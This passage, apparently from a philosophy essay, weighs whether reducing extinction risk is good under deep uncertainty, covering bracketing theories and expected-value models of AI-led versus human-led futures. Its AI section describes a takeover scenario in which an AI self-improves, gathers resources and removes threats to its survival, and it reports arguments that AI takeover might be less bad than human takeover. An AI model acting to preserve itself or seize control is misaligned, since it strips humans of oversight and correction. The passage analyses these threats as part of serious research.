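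But the package is not better than the institutions project alone on every function. Adding the survival project changes expected value by between −0.00196 and +0.00404, so if the foundation can fund the projects separately, it may fund only the institutions project. It is not permitted to fund only the survival project, because the package is better by 0.00324 whatever p is. The certain benefit comes entirely from the institutions project, and it is still unclear whether reducing extinction risk is good.

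Hedging looks less attractive when the budget is fixed. Suppose the foundation can make two grants, and a second grant to the same project achieves as much as the first. Splitting the budget is best only if p is between about 0.658 and 0.662. Below that range, both grants should go to institutions, and above it, both should go to survival. Tossing a coin to choose between those two options has almost the same expected value as splitting, and if splitting cost an extra 0.0001 in administration, the coin toss would be better on every function.

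Elliott Thornley generalized this kind of comparison in an argument that won the competition Aldred and Tremlett describe. Under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best on any function, some random mixture of other options beats it on every function. Thornley therefore advises ruling out such options and choosing one that is uniquely best on some function. Many hedged budgets would fail that test, so a donor who splits money between causes because it feels safer may need a further reason, such as diminishing returns.

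The bigger problem, as before, is finding a project that reliably makes the future better. To make the package safe at p = 0.4, the project has to raise the chance of a good future by at least 0.00123. It can't serve as a hedge if it might make the future worse, as a refuge from tyranny could if it became a base for the next tyrant.

### Setting effects aside

Many people naturally respond to this uncertainty by acting on the effects they can judge and ignoring the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this response into a decision theory. It presents the theory as a different view of what we ought to do, rather than as a shortcut to the highest expected value.

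They start from Mogensen's two charities. In their model, the bednets give 10 units of welfare to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and Make-A-Wish gives 1 unit to a sick child. A third beneficiary stands for everyone in the future, with welfare of −100 if natural resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish. Suppose it is between 0.2 and 0.8 if the donor chooses the nets. The total expected value is then 6 for Make-A-Wish and between −60 and +30 for the nets, so maximality permits either gift.

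An option is better for a group if its expected value for the group, added up across the members, is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. If the functions disagree about which option is better, the comparison is undecided for that group. Kollin and colleagues propose two procedures:

- **Bottom-up bracketing** considers each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom the comparison is undecided, and adds up the effects on the rest.
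- **Top-down bracketing** looks for groups for which the comparison is decided, and which can't include anyone else without making it undecided. It prefers an option that is better for at least one of these groups and worse for none.

Both procedures drop the future in this example, because the comparison is undecided for the future alone and for any group that includes it. Counting only the two children, the nets are better by 10 to 1. But the future drops out only if the range for the nets extends below 0.3. Kollin and colleagues start the range at exactly 0.3, which makes Make-A-Wish at least as good for the future on every function and better on most, so the future would still count.

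The procedures disagree in the next example, where an event might have any probability from 0 to 1.

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cal 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cal 10 |
| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cal 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cal 0 |

Ann is certainly better off with A. For Ben and for Cal, the comparison depends on the unknown probability. Under bottom-up bracketing, we leave them both out and choose A, although B produces 20 units in total whatever happens and A produces only 11. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a better total in every possible case is better. Top-down bracketing compares the options for the group as a whole, so we keep all three people and choose B. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

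*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, defends the other choice. Ann would object to B, while Ben and Cal, given what we know, have no complaint about either option. The essay argues that if our reasons to help come from individual people, we should ask what is better for each person before we add anything up. It supports this with the example of an infinite line of people, one at each whole-number level of welfare. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at each level, so someone who looks only at the pattern sees no improvement, although every person is better off.

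The infinite line shows that it matters who has which level of welfare, but not that we should ignore what Ben and Cal are certain to gain between them. If they could agree beforehand to share equally, each would get 10 under B and 5 under A, so both would object to A. Welfare can't usually be shared like that, but the possibility makes it hard to dismiss their joint interest just because neither has a complaint alone.

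Top-down bracketing has its own odd result. If we add Dee, who fares exactly as Ann does, it favours A for Ann and Ben alone and for Cal and Dee alone, but B for all four together.

### Going round in circles

Either version of bracketing can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people.

| Option | Ann | Ben if the event happens | Ben if it doesn't |
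|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is undecided whether X or Y is better for Ben, so X beats Y because it is better for Ann. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because Ben is better off with Z by 8 or 10 units, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2. The ranking is circular because Ben's interests are set aside in the first two comparisons but counted in the third.

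Some philosophers think the meaning of "better than" rules out cycles. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a view about what to choose, not about what is better. They also answer the worry that nothing is left to choose when every option loses to another, by saying that we can rule out an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. This test keeps all three options but rules out a slightly worse copy of X.

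A money pump is harder to answer. Someone who has X can swap it for a slightly worse copy. If they refuse, they can swap X for Y, and if they refuse that too, they can swap X for Z. Reasoning backwards, they would take Z at the last step, so they should take Y before that, and the copy of X is better than Y. They therefore accept the copy at the start and end up with a worse version of what they had. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out any plan that the person would have reason to abandon when expected values are compared function by function. They then apply bracketing to the remaining plans, and the person ends up with Y. However, this means turning down the copy of X, which bracketing ranks above Y in a direct comparison. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best version, particularly when someone could gather information that would change which effects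 drop out.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has another objection, that bracketing drops the undecided part of a comparison, so even a tiny bonus settles it. Yet, as the foundation's bonus of 0.0001 showed, a small reason needn't settle an undecided comparison. Kollin and colleagues say that Hedden's argument assumes what they deny, since on their view an undecided beneficiary gives no reason either way. That makes the theory consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the distant future gives us strong reasons that we can't weigh. DiGiovanni co-wrote the paper, but has said that he still cares about the effects he can't judge, so he isn't sure a bracketed verdict has much moral urgency. Impartial Partially replies that we act on a certain benefit without hesitation even when the remaining effects will be either enormously good or enormously bad, provided both are equally likely.

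### What happens to extinction

Suppose the foundation treats the whole future as a single beneficiary. The survival project changes the future's expected value by between −0.002 and +0.004. Because that change could be negative or positive, bracketing sets it aside. This leaves only the effects on people alive today, 80 million of whom the project saves in expectation. Bracketing therefore requires the foundation to fund the project rather than leave the money idle, whereas maximality permits either.

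But benefits to future generations no longer count in the project's favour, so it has to compete with other ways of helping people alive now or soon. The $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes costs at least $3,100 per year of life saved among present people, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. Bracketing would therefore favour the health charities until they ran out of cheap opportunities. For work on extinction to do better, it would have to be unusually cheap or the danger unusually high. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping in the near term over trying to shape the distant future.

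The project must also do more good than charities that help animals, and animals may affect the comparison between survival and extinction. If farmed animals have bad lives, extinction would prevent the breeding of billions more within a few years. Someone may be sure of this but unable to say how it compares with the deaths of 8 billion people. Top-down bracketing then produces one group built around the people, which favours survival, and another built around the animals, which favours extinction, so it does not rank either outcome above the other. Clifton describes the same problem for campaigns against eating meat, which spare farmed animals but may increase the number of wild animals that suffer.

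Bracketing also doesn't help when it is unclear whether a project works. Kollin and colleagues give the example of nuclear disarmament, which might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. If the foundation's project could change the probability of survival by anything from −0.002 to +0.01, the expected effect on people now alive ranges from 16 million deaths to 80 million lives saved. Bracketing then sets aside the effects on them too, which leaves no reason to favour the project.

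### People or places?

All this assumed that the future counts as one beneficiary. The result changes if the beneficiaries are individual people. If we give non-existence a welfare of zero, the project is better on every function for someone who would live happily in a good future, because it raises the chance that they exist, and worse on every function for someone who would be miserable in a bad one. So we set nobody aside, and adding up everyone's gains and losses gives the original range from −0.002 to +0.004. Clifton raised this problem in reply to Impartial Partially's essay.

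Bracketing gives more guidance about the far future when it is applied to regions of space and time rather than to people. A particular square mile in the year 3000 might contain somebody happy or somebody wretched, so the comparison is undecided for that region and bracketing sets it aside. But Clifton concedes that regions don't seem to matter morally, and bracketing by people gives the foundation no firmer answer than it had before.

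Impartial Partially rejects the assumption that non-existence has a welfare of zero, but holds that the prospect of someone being miserable is a reason not to create them. If an action would save one person from malaria but also create a chance of someone else's misery, and we can't say how large that chance is, the essay holds that either choice is permissible. On this view, a theory that always gave a firm answer would be mistaken. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it means giving up on using the theory to settle whether to prevent extinction.

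Mogensen, one of the judges who commented on the essay, sees a problem even when the choice doesn't affect who exists. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cal, we could call whoever would get 20 units under B "Twiggy". Twiggy is certain to be worse off under A, so we can no longer say that A is worse for nobody. DiGiovanni, another judge, finds moments of a person's life a more plausible unit than whole lives, though he doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will give much guidance. Michael St Jules suggests matching people who exist under one option with similar people who exist under another, for instance through shared ancestry. This would let us set aside more of the future, but it treats different people as stand-ins for each other.

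In a simpler counterexample from Toby Crisford, an action gives you a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure somebody in a hundred years, and has large unknown effects on the long-run future. If those effects might make up for the injury, bracketing sets the injured person aside and favours taking the snack. Impartial Partially answers that if we can predict the injury, we probably aren't clueless about that person's life, and that we have a duty not to injure people in any case. Jim Buhler added that you don't know how the snack will affect your own life as a whole, so you might be set aside as well.

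### Dropping undecided moral views

DiGiovanni has extended the idea from beneficiaries to moral and other normative views. Suppose someone places most of their confidence in a view that counts all effects on everyone and leaves every choice undecided. Averaging that view with ordinary morality would still leave every choice undecided, even whether to kick a puppy. DiGiovanni proposes dropping views from the average when including them would leave the comparison undecided, and acting on the rest. Under this proposal, the person shouldn't kick the puppy, because doing so is wrong on every view they hold that settles the question.

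The view that adds up all future welfare doesn't tell the foundation what to do. If the foundation also gives some weight to a duty to protect people now alive, that duty can determine its choice. This would answer the earlier question of why we may act on what we owe to the living when we can't judge the total effects.

However, the answer depends on how we count views. In an example from Kuutti Lappalainen that DiGiovanni discusses, an engineer has to decide whether to report a dangerous design flaw to the press or only inside her company. Both choices are permissible if she divides her confidence between two views, but only one is if she splits each view into two narrower ones. In the title of an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), Ameenah makes the stronger claim that the case for near-term priorities collapses once the theory has a rule for dividing up views.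 DiGiovanni thinks his approach probably favours near-term work, but accepts that someone who weighs the views differently could reasonably favour the long term.

### Betting that we aren't clueless

Another response is to wager on our best guess. If the guess is reliable, we gain by acting on it, and if we are clueless about which choice is better, we lose nothing. This works only if the project's expected value is exactly zero when we are clueless. Suppose the foundation gives a 10% chance that its best guess is reliable, in which case the project is worth +0.002. If the project is worth zero in the other 90% of cases, its overall expected value is +0.0002. But if its value in those cases could be anywhere from −0.002 to +0.004, the overall value ranges from −0.0016 to +0.0038, and the foundation still can't tell whether the project does more good than harm.

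In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) defends a more careful version. In the paper's example, a gambler with no memories has seen 99 red balls from a box of 100 and must bet on the colour of the last. The chance of red is still one half if the gambler began by treating every arrangement of colours as equally likely, but over 99% if they began by favouring simple patterns. Crisford thinks the gambler may have no evidence for either starting point, but can sensibly act on the second because it makes learning possible.

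Crisford then proposes that ethics start from the assumption that two actions usually differ in value by no more than a single life might contain. Under this assumption, weak arguments for enormous effects barely change the estimate. Suppose all the distributions are bell-shaped and the starting estimate is 0, with a spread of 1 unit. A speculative argument that an action does 10^10 units of good, give or take 10^10, moves the estimate to about 10^-10. A careful trial that finds a benefit of 1 unit, give or take 0.1, moves it to 0.99.

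This keeps a donor from being swayed by every clever story about the far future. But most of that protection comes from the starting assumption, which implies before any evidence comes in that almost no choice matters much more than one life. This nearly denies the premise that made extinction seem so important. Crisford presents the assumption as a choice we can make on practical grounds, and someone who expects 10^24 future lives has no obligation to adopt it.

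### Reasons that don't depend on future welfare

Some philosophers think that we have reasons to preserve humanity whether or not future lives are good overall. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a species or a language might be, and that this gives us reason to want it to continue. G. A. Cohen held that we should preserve existing things of value, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. He was not writing mainly about extinction, but the idea applies naturally to humanity. Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that everyone will die soon after our own natural deaths. Cancer research, scholarship and many other projects would seem much less worthwhile, which suggests that our lives depend more than we realise on the prospect of people coming after us. He also thinks that many of us care about humanity and want it to go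 on.

If the foundation adds these reasons to its sum, they settle the running example only if humanity's survival is worth at least a fifth of a good future. If they are reasons of another kind, they might settle the choice when future welfare does not, as DiGiovanni's theory allows. An impartial altruist may object that it is arbitrary to value humanity regardless of what it does to other beings. Frick and Cohen can reply that their reasons are not absolute and could give way if humanity became monstrous, but then we would need to know how likely that is.

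Unlike the usual argument about extinction, these reasons don't obviously depend on a vast population or the settlement of other planets. A few million people living decently for a very long time might be enough, so a well-stocked refuge looks like a better investment than it would to someone hoping for 10^24 lives.

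## Does the answer change when the risk comes from AI?

An AI system that killed everyone might carry on with a civilisation of its own, whereas a pandemic that did so would leave nobody to carry on human civilisation. Greaves and MacAskill describe the classic scenario in which a system about as capable as a human designs better and better versions of itself until it is far more capable than we are. It gathers resources and removes threats to its survival, because both help with almost any goal, and then it settles other star systems. It would need a huge workforce, probably made up of other AI systems, which Greaves and MacAskill think could well have moral status.

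People use "extinction risk from AI" for at least three disasters. In the first, AI helps to kill everyone and then stops running. For example, someone might use it to design a pathogen, and no machine could keep the power stations going afterwards. This is a pandemic with an unusual cause, so the earlier break-even formula still applies. In the second, AI kills everyone and keeps running. In the third, AI takes control and leaves people alive but powerless. This isn't extinction, but the same projects usually aim to prevent it.

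Whether an AI takeover kills everyone may matter little to the total value of the next million years. The people alive today would care enormously, but 8 billion people are a tiny part of a future population of 10^24. The total depends more on who decides how to use the planets and stars that humanity might otherwise have settled.

### A new break-even point

Let H be the expected value of a human-led future and A the expected value of an AI-led one. A world with neither still has the value 0. If a project lowers the probability of takeover by d and raises the probability of a human-led future by the same amount, it changes expected value by

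d × (H − A).

So the project breaks even when the two futures are equally good. In the earlier notation, H is pV − (1 − p)W, where p is now the probability that a human-led future is good. Setting this equal to A gives

p = (W + A) / (V + W).

If A is 0, this reduces to the old formula. With V = W = 1, the break-even credence is 0.4 if the AI-led future is worth −0.2, and 0.7 if it is worth +0.4. The foundation's credences range from 0.4 to 0.7, so a fairly modest change of opinion about AI-led futures can make its project worthwhile or harmful on nearly every credence function in the set.

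Suppose the foundation now works on AI, and its project lowers the probability of takeover from 0.20 to 0.19. H still ranges from −0.2 to +0.4.

| Value of the AI-led future | Change in expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 on every function | −0.002 to +0.004 |
| −0.5 on every function | +0.003 to +0.009 |
| +0.5 on every function | −0.007 to −0.001 |
| 0.1 less than the human-led future on every function | +0.001 |
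| Anything from −0.3 to +0.3, whatever H is | −0.005 to +0.007 |

When the AI-led future is always slightly worse than the human-led one, the project is worth exactly +0.001, even though the foundation can't say whether either future is better than nothing. Someone whose doubts apply equally to both futures could easily be in this position. If they don't know whether digital minds can suffer, or how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering, the answers would raise or lower H and A together, so the uncertainty partly cancels in the difference. Uncertainty about whether the future will be good is then less of a problem for work on AI than for work on pandemics.

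Greaves and MacAskill rely on this when they say that their case for longtermism holds even if the continuation of civilisation would be bad in expectation. There will be a large population whether or not AI takes over, so work on AI safety affects how well those beings live. They add that this argument should appeal to people who see no value in creating extra happy lives, since the number of lives is roughly fixed.

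The argument works only if the AI systems matter morally. If they have no experiences and create no beings that do, the AI-led future has a value of about 0, apart from any animals or people left in it, as in the first row of the table. It would then be better than the human-led future on any credence function where the human-led future is bad on average. So someone who hopes that working on AI will avoid the question of whether the future will be good or bad has to take a view on whether AI systems are conscious.

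People and AI might also share the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the assumption that nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. One of its reasons is that different groups may divide up the available resources. If people kept a tenth of the resources after a takeover, and value were proportional to resources, the result would be worth 0.1H + 0.9A. Preventing the takeover would then gain 0.9 × (H − A) for each unit of probability, which has the same sign as H − A but is slightly smaller in size.

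The chance of an AI takeover also affects the case for preventing pandemics. If humanity avoids a pandemic, it may still lose control to AI later, with probability t. Survival is therefore worth (1 − t)H + tA, where H is the expected value of a human-led future and A that of an AI-led one. On a credence function where H is +0.4 and A is −0.5, survival is worth 0.4 − 0.9t, which is negative if t is above about 44%. Someone could be confident that people would use the future well and still doubt that preventing a pandemic is good, because they think people are likely enough to lose control of that future to AI.

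Aliens might settle our region of space if humans die out and leave no successors, which makes the value of extinction hard to judge. After an AI takeover, AI systems would occupy that region instead, so much of this uncertainty wouldn't affect how a takeover compares with human survival. But people and AI systems might treat any aliens they met very differently, and we know very little about how either would behave.

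### How good would an AI-led future be?

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to expect AI systems that don't share human preferences to do worse than the alternative, because under total utilitarianism it doesn't matter whose preferences shape the future. A key consideration in the paper is whether these systems are less likely than their alternatives to be conscious or to create other conscious beings.

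One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out that if humans and unaligned AI systems would both leave most of the possible value unrealised, it oddly follows that humanity should be eager to hand most of its resources to a carefully designed successor whose moral views people could agree were reasonable. H and A would both be small compared with the value of this third option. The commenter also suggests that people who want to use vast amounts of computation for good ends could buy it from people who don't care about it. That would raise H, because a small altruistic minority could have a large influence through trade, but after an AI takeover the minority might have nothing left to trade with.

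Much of the recent argument is about which humans would be in charge. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* tentatively concludes that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person. People vary widely in how kind they are, and those willing to seize the world are more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They might also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely of AI. Today's AI systems are mostly humble, open-minded and cooperative in conversation.

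In the model, how today's AI systems talk is evidence about A only to the extent that a system that took over would resemble them, and it may not. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* concedes that if AI seizes power, its designers have failed to instil norms such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, which is some evidence that they also failed to instil good values. The AI might have very alien values and do nothing worthwhile, which is less likely with a human.

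The comparison with a human dictator matters because preventing an AI takeover could allow a dictator to take power. Technical work that makes AI systems do what their operators intend also helps operators with terrible intentions. Greaves and MacAskill worry about an authoritarian leader who uses AI to achieve world domination, replaces soldiers and police with machines that will never rebel, and eventually hands power to a system trained to share his goals. Suppose an AI-led future is worth +0.2, an ordinary human-led future +0.4 and a permanent dictatorship −0.5. If a share m of the takeovers that a project prevents lead to dictatorship instead, the average result is 0.4 − 0.9m, which is worse than an AI-led future once m exceeds about 22%.

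Still, few people who work on AI safety are trying to choose between a human takeover and an AI takeover. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* says the relevant comparison is between the average future in which humans control AI and the average future in which AI is in control. The commenter then refines this to a comparison between the average future in which we barely solve the problem of controlling AI and the average future in which we barely fail.

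The estimated value of a safety project can change a lot when we count only the cases in which it affects the outcome. If the problem turns out to be easy, people will solve it without the foundation's help, and if it is hopeless, the money is wasted. The project changes the outcome only in the cases in between. In those cases, the AI may have nearly the values its designers wanted, and the people who keep control may have done so in a rush and with bad institutions. Suppose the average human-led future is worth +0.4 and the average AI-led future −0.2, but in the borderline cases they are worth +0.2 and +0.1. The project is then worth 0.1 instead of 0.6 for each unit of probability it shifts from AI control to human control. Anyone who judges AI takeover by the most extreme stories and human control by the most hopeful ones will overestimate what a safety project achieves.

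### Greaves and MacAskill on imprecision

Greaves and MacAskill think AI offers an unusually good opportunity to affect the far future, because human control and AI control could both be what they call persistent states. Once the world enters such a state, it will probably stay there for a very long time. A ruling AI could copy itself indefinitely and watch every part of society, so the effects of pushing the world towards one state or the other wouldn't fade as the effects of most actions do.

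"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse in the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would then lower the total risk by at least a thousandth of a percentage point. With 10^24 future beings, every $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. With only 10^14, it would do as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on bednets.

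The estimate falls to just 0.001 lives saved per $100 if there will be only 10^14 future people, the chance of catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion prevents only 0.001% of catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill say that no reasonable credal set contains even one probability function that gives so low a figure, so no plausible amount of imprecision undermines their case. They admit that this is less clear than the claim that nobody could reasonably hold such pessimistic precise credences. They made this argument in 2021. In the 2025 version of the paper, they still hold that ordinary expected value can handle possibilities nobody has thought of, and they list cluelessness among the problems that need more research.

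The figure of 0.001 lives is a surprising threshold because it comes from multiplying a population, a probability and a success rate. None of these can be negative, so the result can be tiny but never below zero. Imprecision about them is therefore imprecision about how much good the spending does. Doubt about whether it does any good comes from something the calculation leaves out, such as the chance that safety work causes some catastrophes as well as preventing others.

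Suppose that on one probability function in the credal set, spending $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes but causes 1.1% more. With 10^24 future beings, that is an expected loss of 100 billion lives per $100. So if the set includes a function on which the spending causes even slightly more catastrophes than it prevents, the lowest estimate of lives saved per $100 is enormously negative. It then hardly matters whether the set also includes a function on which $100 saves only 0.001 lives.

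Greaves and MacAskill consider backfiring, and say it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". For somebody with precise credences, that is enough, because even a slightly higher probability of success than of backfiring gives an immense expected benefit. For somebody with a credal set, every function in the set has to give success the higher probability. Even if it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely, some reasonable function may still make backfiring slightly more likely.

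### Four outcomes

DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, credits Anni Leskelä with a distinction between two things a project needs. A project that aims to lower the probability of AI takeover has **outcome robustness** if lowering that probability would be good on balance. It has **implementation robustness** if it does lower the probability, without other effects that might outweigh the benefit. The argument for either kind of robustness shouldn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as considerations nobody has discovered yet.

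Outcome robustness is in doubt because "human-led" and "AI-led" are coarse descriptions. DiGiovanni says the two kinds of future could differ systematically in many ways, some favouring one and some the other, especially once we include contact with aliens and acausal trade. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Implementation robustness is in doubt because a safety project might make AI companies complacent, or increase the chance of extinction by another route, such as a great-power war fought with new weapons.

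A project can easily have one kind of robustness without the other. DiGiovanni gives the example of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. The campaign might prevent atrocities against AI systems and encourage them to cooperate with people, but it might also make people so sympathetic to AI that a hostile system finds it easier to take over. Someone could therefore be certain that better treatment of digital minds is good without knowing whether the campaign is good overall.

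DiGiovanni combines both doubts in a model of the effects of a particular kind of AI safety research. The model has four possible outcomes: a rogue AI settles space and makes its values permanent, benevolent humans do so, malevolent humans do so, or something else happens, such as aliens settling space because nobody from Earth does. The research changes the probability of these outcomes. Its value is found by multiplying each change in probability by the value of that outcome and adding the results.

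| Outcome | Possible shift in probability | Possible value | Shift in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 | −0.020 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 | +0.010 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever balances the others | −0.5 to 0.1 | +0.001 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 | +0.009 |

DiGiovanni's scale puts the value of the rogue AI's future between 0 and 1, so a value of 0 doesn't mean extinction. The choice of zero point doesn't matter because the four shifts sum to zero, so adding the same amount to the value of every outcome leaves the total unchanged.

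In the worked example, the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7, the malevolent humans' −0.2 and anything else 0. If the benevolent humans' future is worth 2.0, the project changes expected value by

(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2 and nothing else changes, the second term falls from 0.020 to 0.002, and the total becomes −0.0122. The project cuts the chance of a rogue AI by two percentage points in both cases. It does harm in the second case only because the future it helps to bring about is worth less than the one it prevents.

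The break-even value for the benevolent humans' future is 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI's future. It is this high because only half of the probability that the project takes from the rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, and nearly all the rest goes to outcomes worth nothing. If benevolent humans got the whole 0.02, the break-even value would be 0.7, the same as the value of the rogue AI's future.

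Implementation can fail even if everyone agrees which future is better. In another of DiGiovanni's cases, the benevolent humans' future is worth 0.6, the rogue AI's 0.1 and anything else −0.2. A project that moves 0.002 of probability from the rogue AI to benevolent humans is worth +0.0010. If 0.0016 of that goes to "anything else" instead, perhaps because the project contributes to a war, the project still reduces the chance of a takeover by the same amount, but its total value is about −0.0003.

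In a third case, the project raises the chance of a rogue AI by 0.005 instead of lowering it by 0.005 as intended. The extra probability comes from other outcomes worth 0.5, while the rogue AI's future is worth 0, so the project's value falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

### Are these ranges defensible?

The figures are wild guesses, as DiGiovanni says. A shift of two percentage points is far more than one researcher could expect to achieve, but this doesn't affect the argument, because making every shift a thousand times smaller would leave the sign of each total unchanged. The sign depends on how the shifts compare with each other and how the values compare.

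The individual value ranges seem reasonable. It isn't absurd to give the benevolent humans' future a low value on some function, or to give the rogue AI's future a fairly high one. Even well-meaning people might waste most of the universe, and DiGiovanni wonders whether humans are unusually stubborn about philosophy and whether AI systems would reflect more before settling on their values.

The loss of 0.0122 arises only if the same function values the benevolent humans' future at 0.2 and the rogue AI's at 0.7, so the rogue AI must do three and a half times as well as people who mean well. This is the assumption in the model that most needs an argument. Many reasons for thinking that humans would achieve little, such as the difficulty of finding out what is really valuable, also apply to a rogue AI. With the shifts in the worked example, the project does good whenever the rogue AI's future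 is worth less than about half as much as the benevolent humans'. Someone who thinks the rogue AI's future falls below that threshold on every reasonable function can accept both value ranges in full and still reject the negative total.

The shifts in the example also don't fit well with one of DiGiovanni's remarks. He finds it plausible that when a project prevents people from losing power to AI, the result is usually a benevolent human future. Nearly all of the 0.02 should then go to that future. If it gets 0.02 instead of 0.01, the project is worth +0.026 when that future is worth 2.0 and −0.010 when it is worth 0.2. The sign still changes, but only because the rogue AI's future is still better than the benevolent human one when the latter is worth 0.2.

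DiGiovanni offers mechanisms for the shifts themselves, but no measurements. Safety research might speed up the development of more powerful AI, or draw people away from projects that would have reduced the risk more. These are good reasons to include some chance of backfiring, but they don't show whether backfiring could raise the risk by half as much as success could lower it, which is what the range for rogue AI assumes. In the war case, the project breaks even only if five eighths of the benefit is lost. That seems possible for a project that affects competition between states, but much less plausible for a small piece of technical research.

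So the ranges straddle zero partly by assumption, but Greaves and MacAskill's figures are assumptions too. They say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and their estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is their own judgement. DiGiovanni's position is easier to defend under maximality because he needs only one reasonable function with a negative total, while Greaves and MacAskill need to exclude every such function. A critic could still narrow his ranges by showing that a particular project has few side effects, or that the reasons for pessimism about humans apply at least as strongly to AI.

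DiGiovanni doubts that dividing the four outcomes into finer ones would help settle the matter. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already give 1,024 combinations, and we would still have to guess at the balance of good and bad histories within each. This doubt seems right about the value of AI-led futures, but less clearly so about side effects, because a closer look at one project can at least rule out some of the ways it might backfire.

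### What a high risk changes

Greaves and MacAskill reported in 2021 that experts tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. In one survey they cite, 352 AI researchers gave a median of 5%. Some people who work on the problem now give higher figures for a much shorter period. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

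The benefit to people alive today could justify a large effort to reduce a risk of this size. According to *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through the best health charities. We can apply the same calculation to Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, assuming that each would kill all 8 billion people.

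| Risk of catastrophe | Present lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10% | 8 million | $125 |

Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bednets at about $4,000. At a risk of 0.1%, bednets are the better way to help people now alive, but at 10% the safety work is 32 times as cost-effective. This could reverse the earlier result from bracketing, which favoured health charities over work on extinction. But the figures are probably too favourable to the safety work. When they made their guess, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and the next billion dollars usually achieves less than the first. Preventing a takeover would also save fewer people now alive if the takeover would have left people alive, and the calculation fails altogether if the project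 might raise the risk instead of lowering it.

A high risk does nothing to show whether the long-run effect is good. Suppose the foundation's project prevents a fixed share c of takeovers, whose probability is r. If n is the value of saving the people alive today, the total change is

c × r × (H − A + n).

The risk r multiplies the whole bracket, so it can't change the bracket's sign. With c = 0.1 and A = 0, and ignoring n, a risk of 10% gives the earlier range of −0.002 to +0.004, while a risk of 1% gives −0.0002 to +0.0004. A higher risk raises the stakes for the living and for the far future in the same proportion, so n is still too small to determine the sign for anyone who expects a vast future and counts its lives equally with present ones.

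The possibility of a takeover soon has one advantage for research: people might learn within a few years whether their safety measures are working. DiGiovanni is less hopeful, because we have no experience of shaping the values of systems more intelligent than ourselves. Even with excellent feedback, engineers would mainly learn whether their safeguards hold, not whether the minds that might replace us would have lives worth living.
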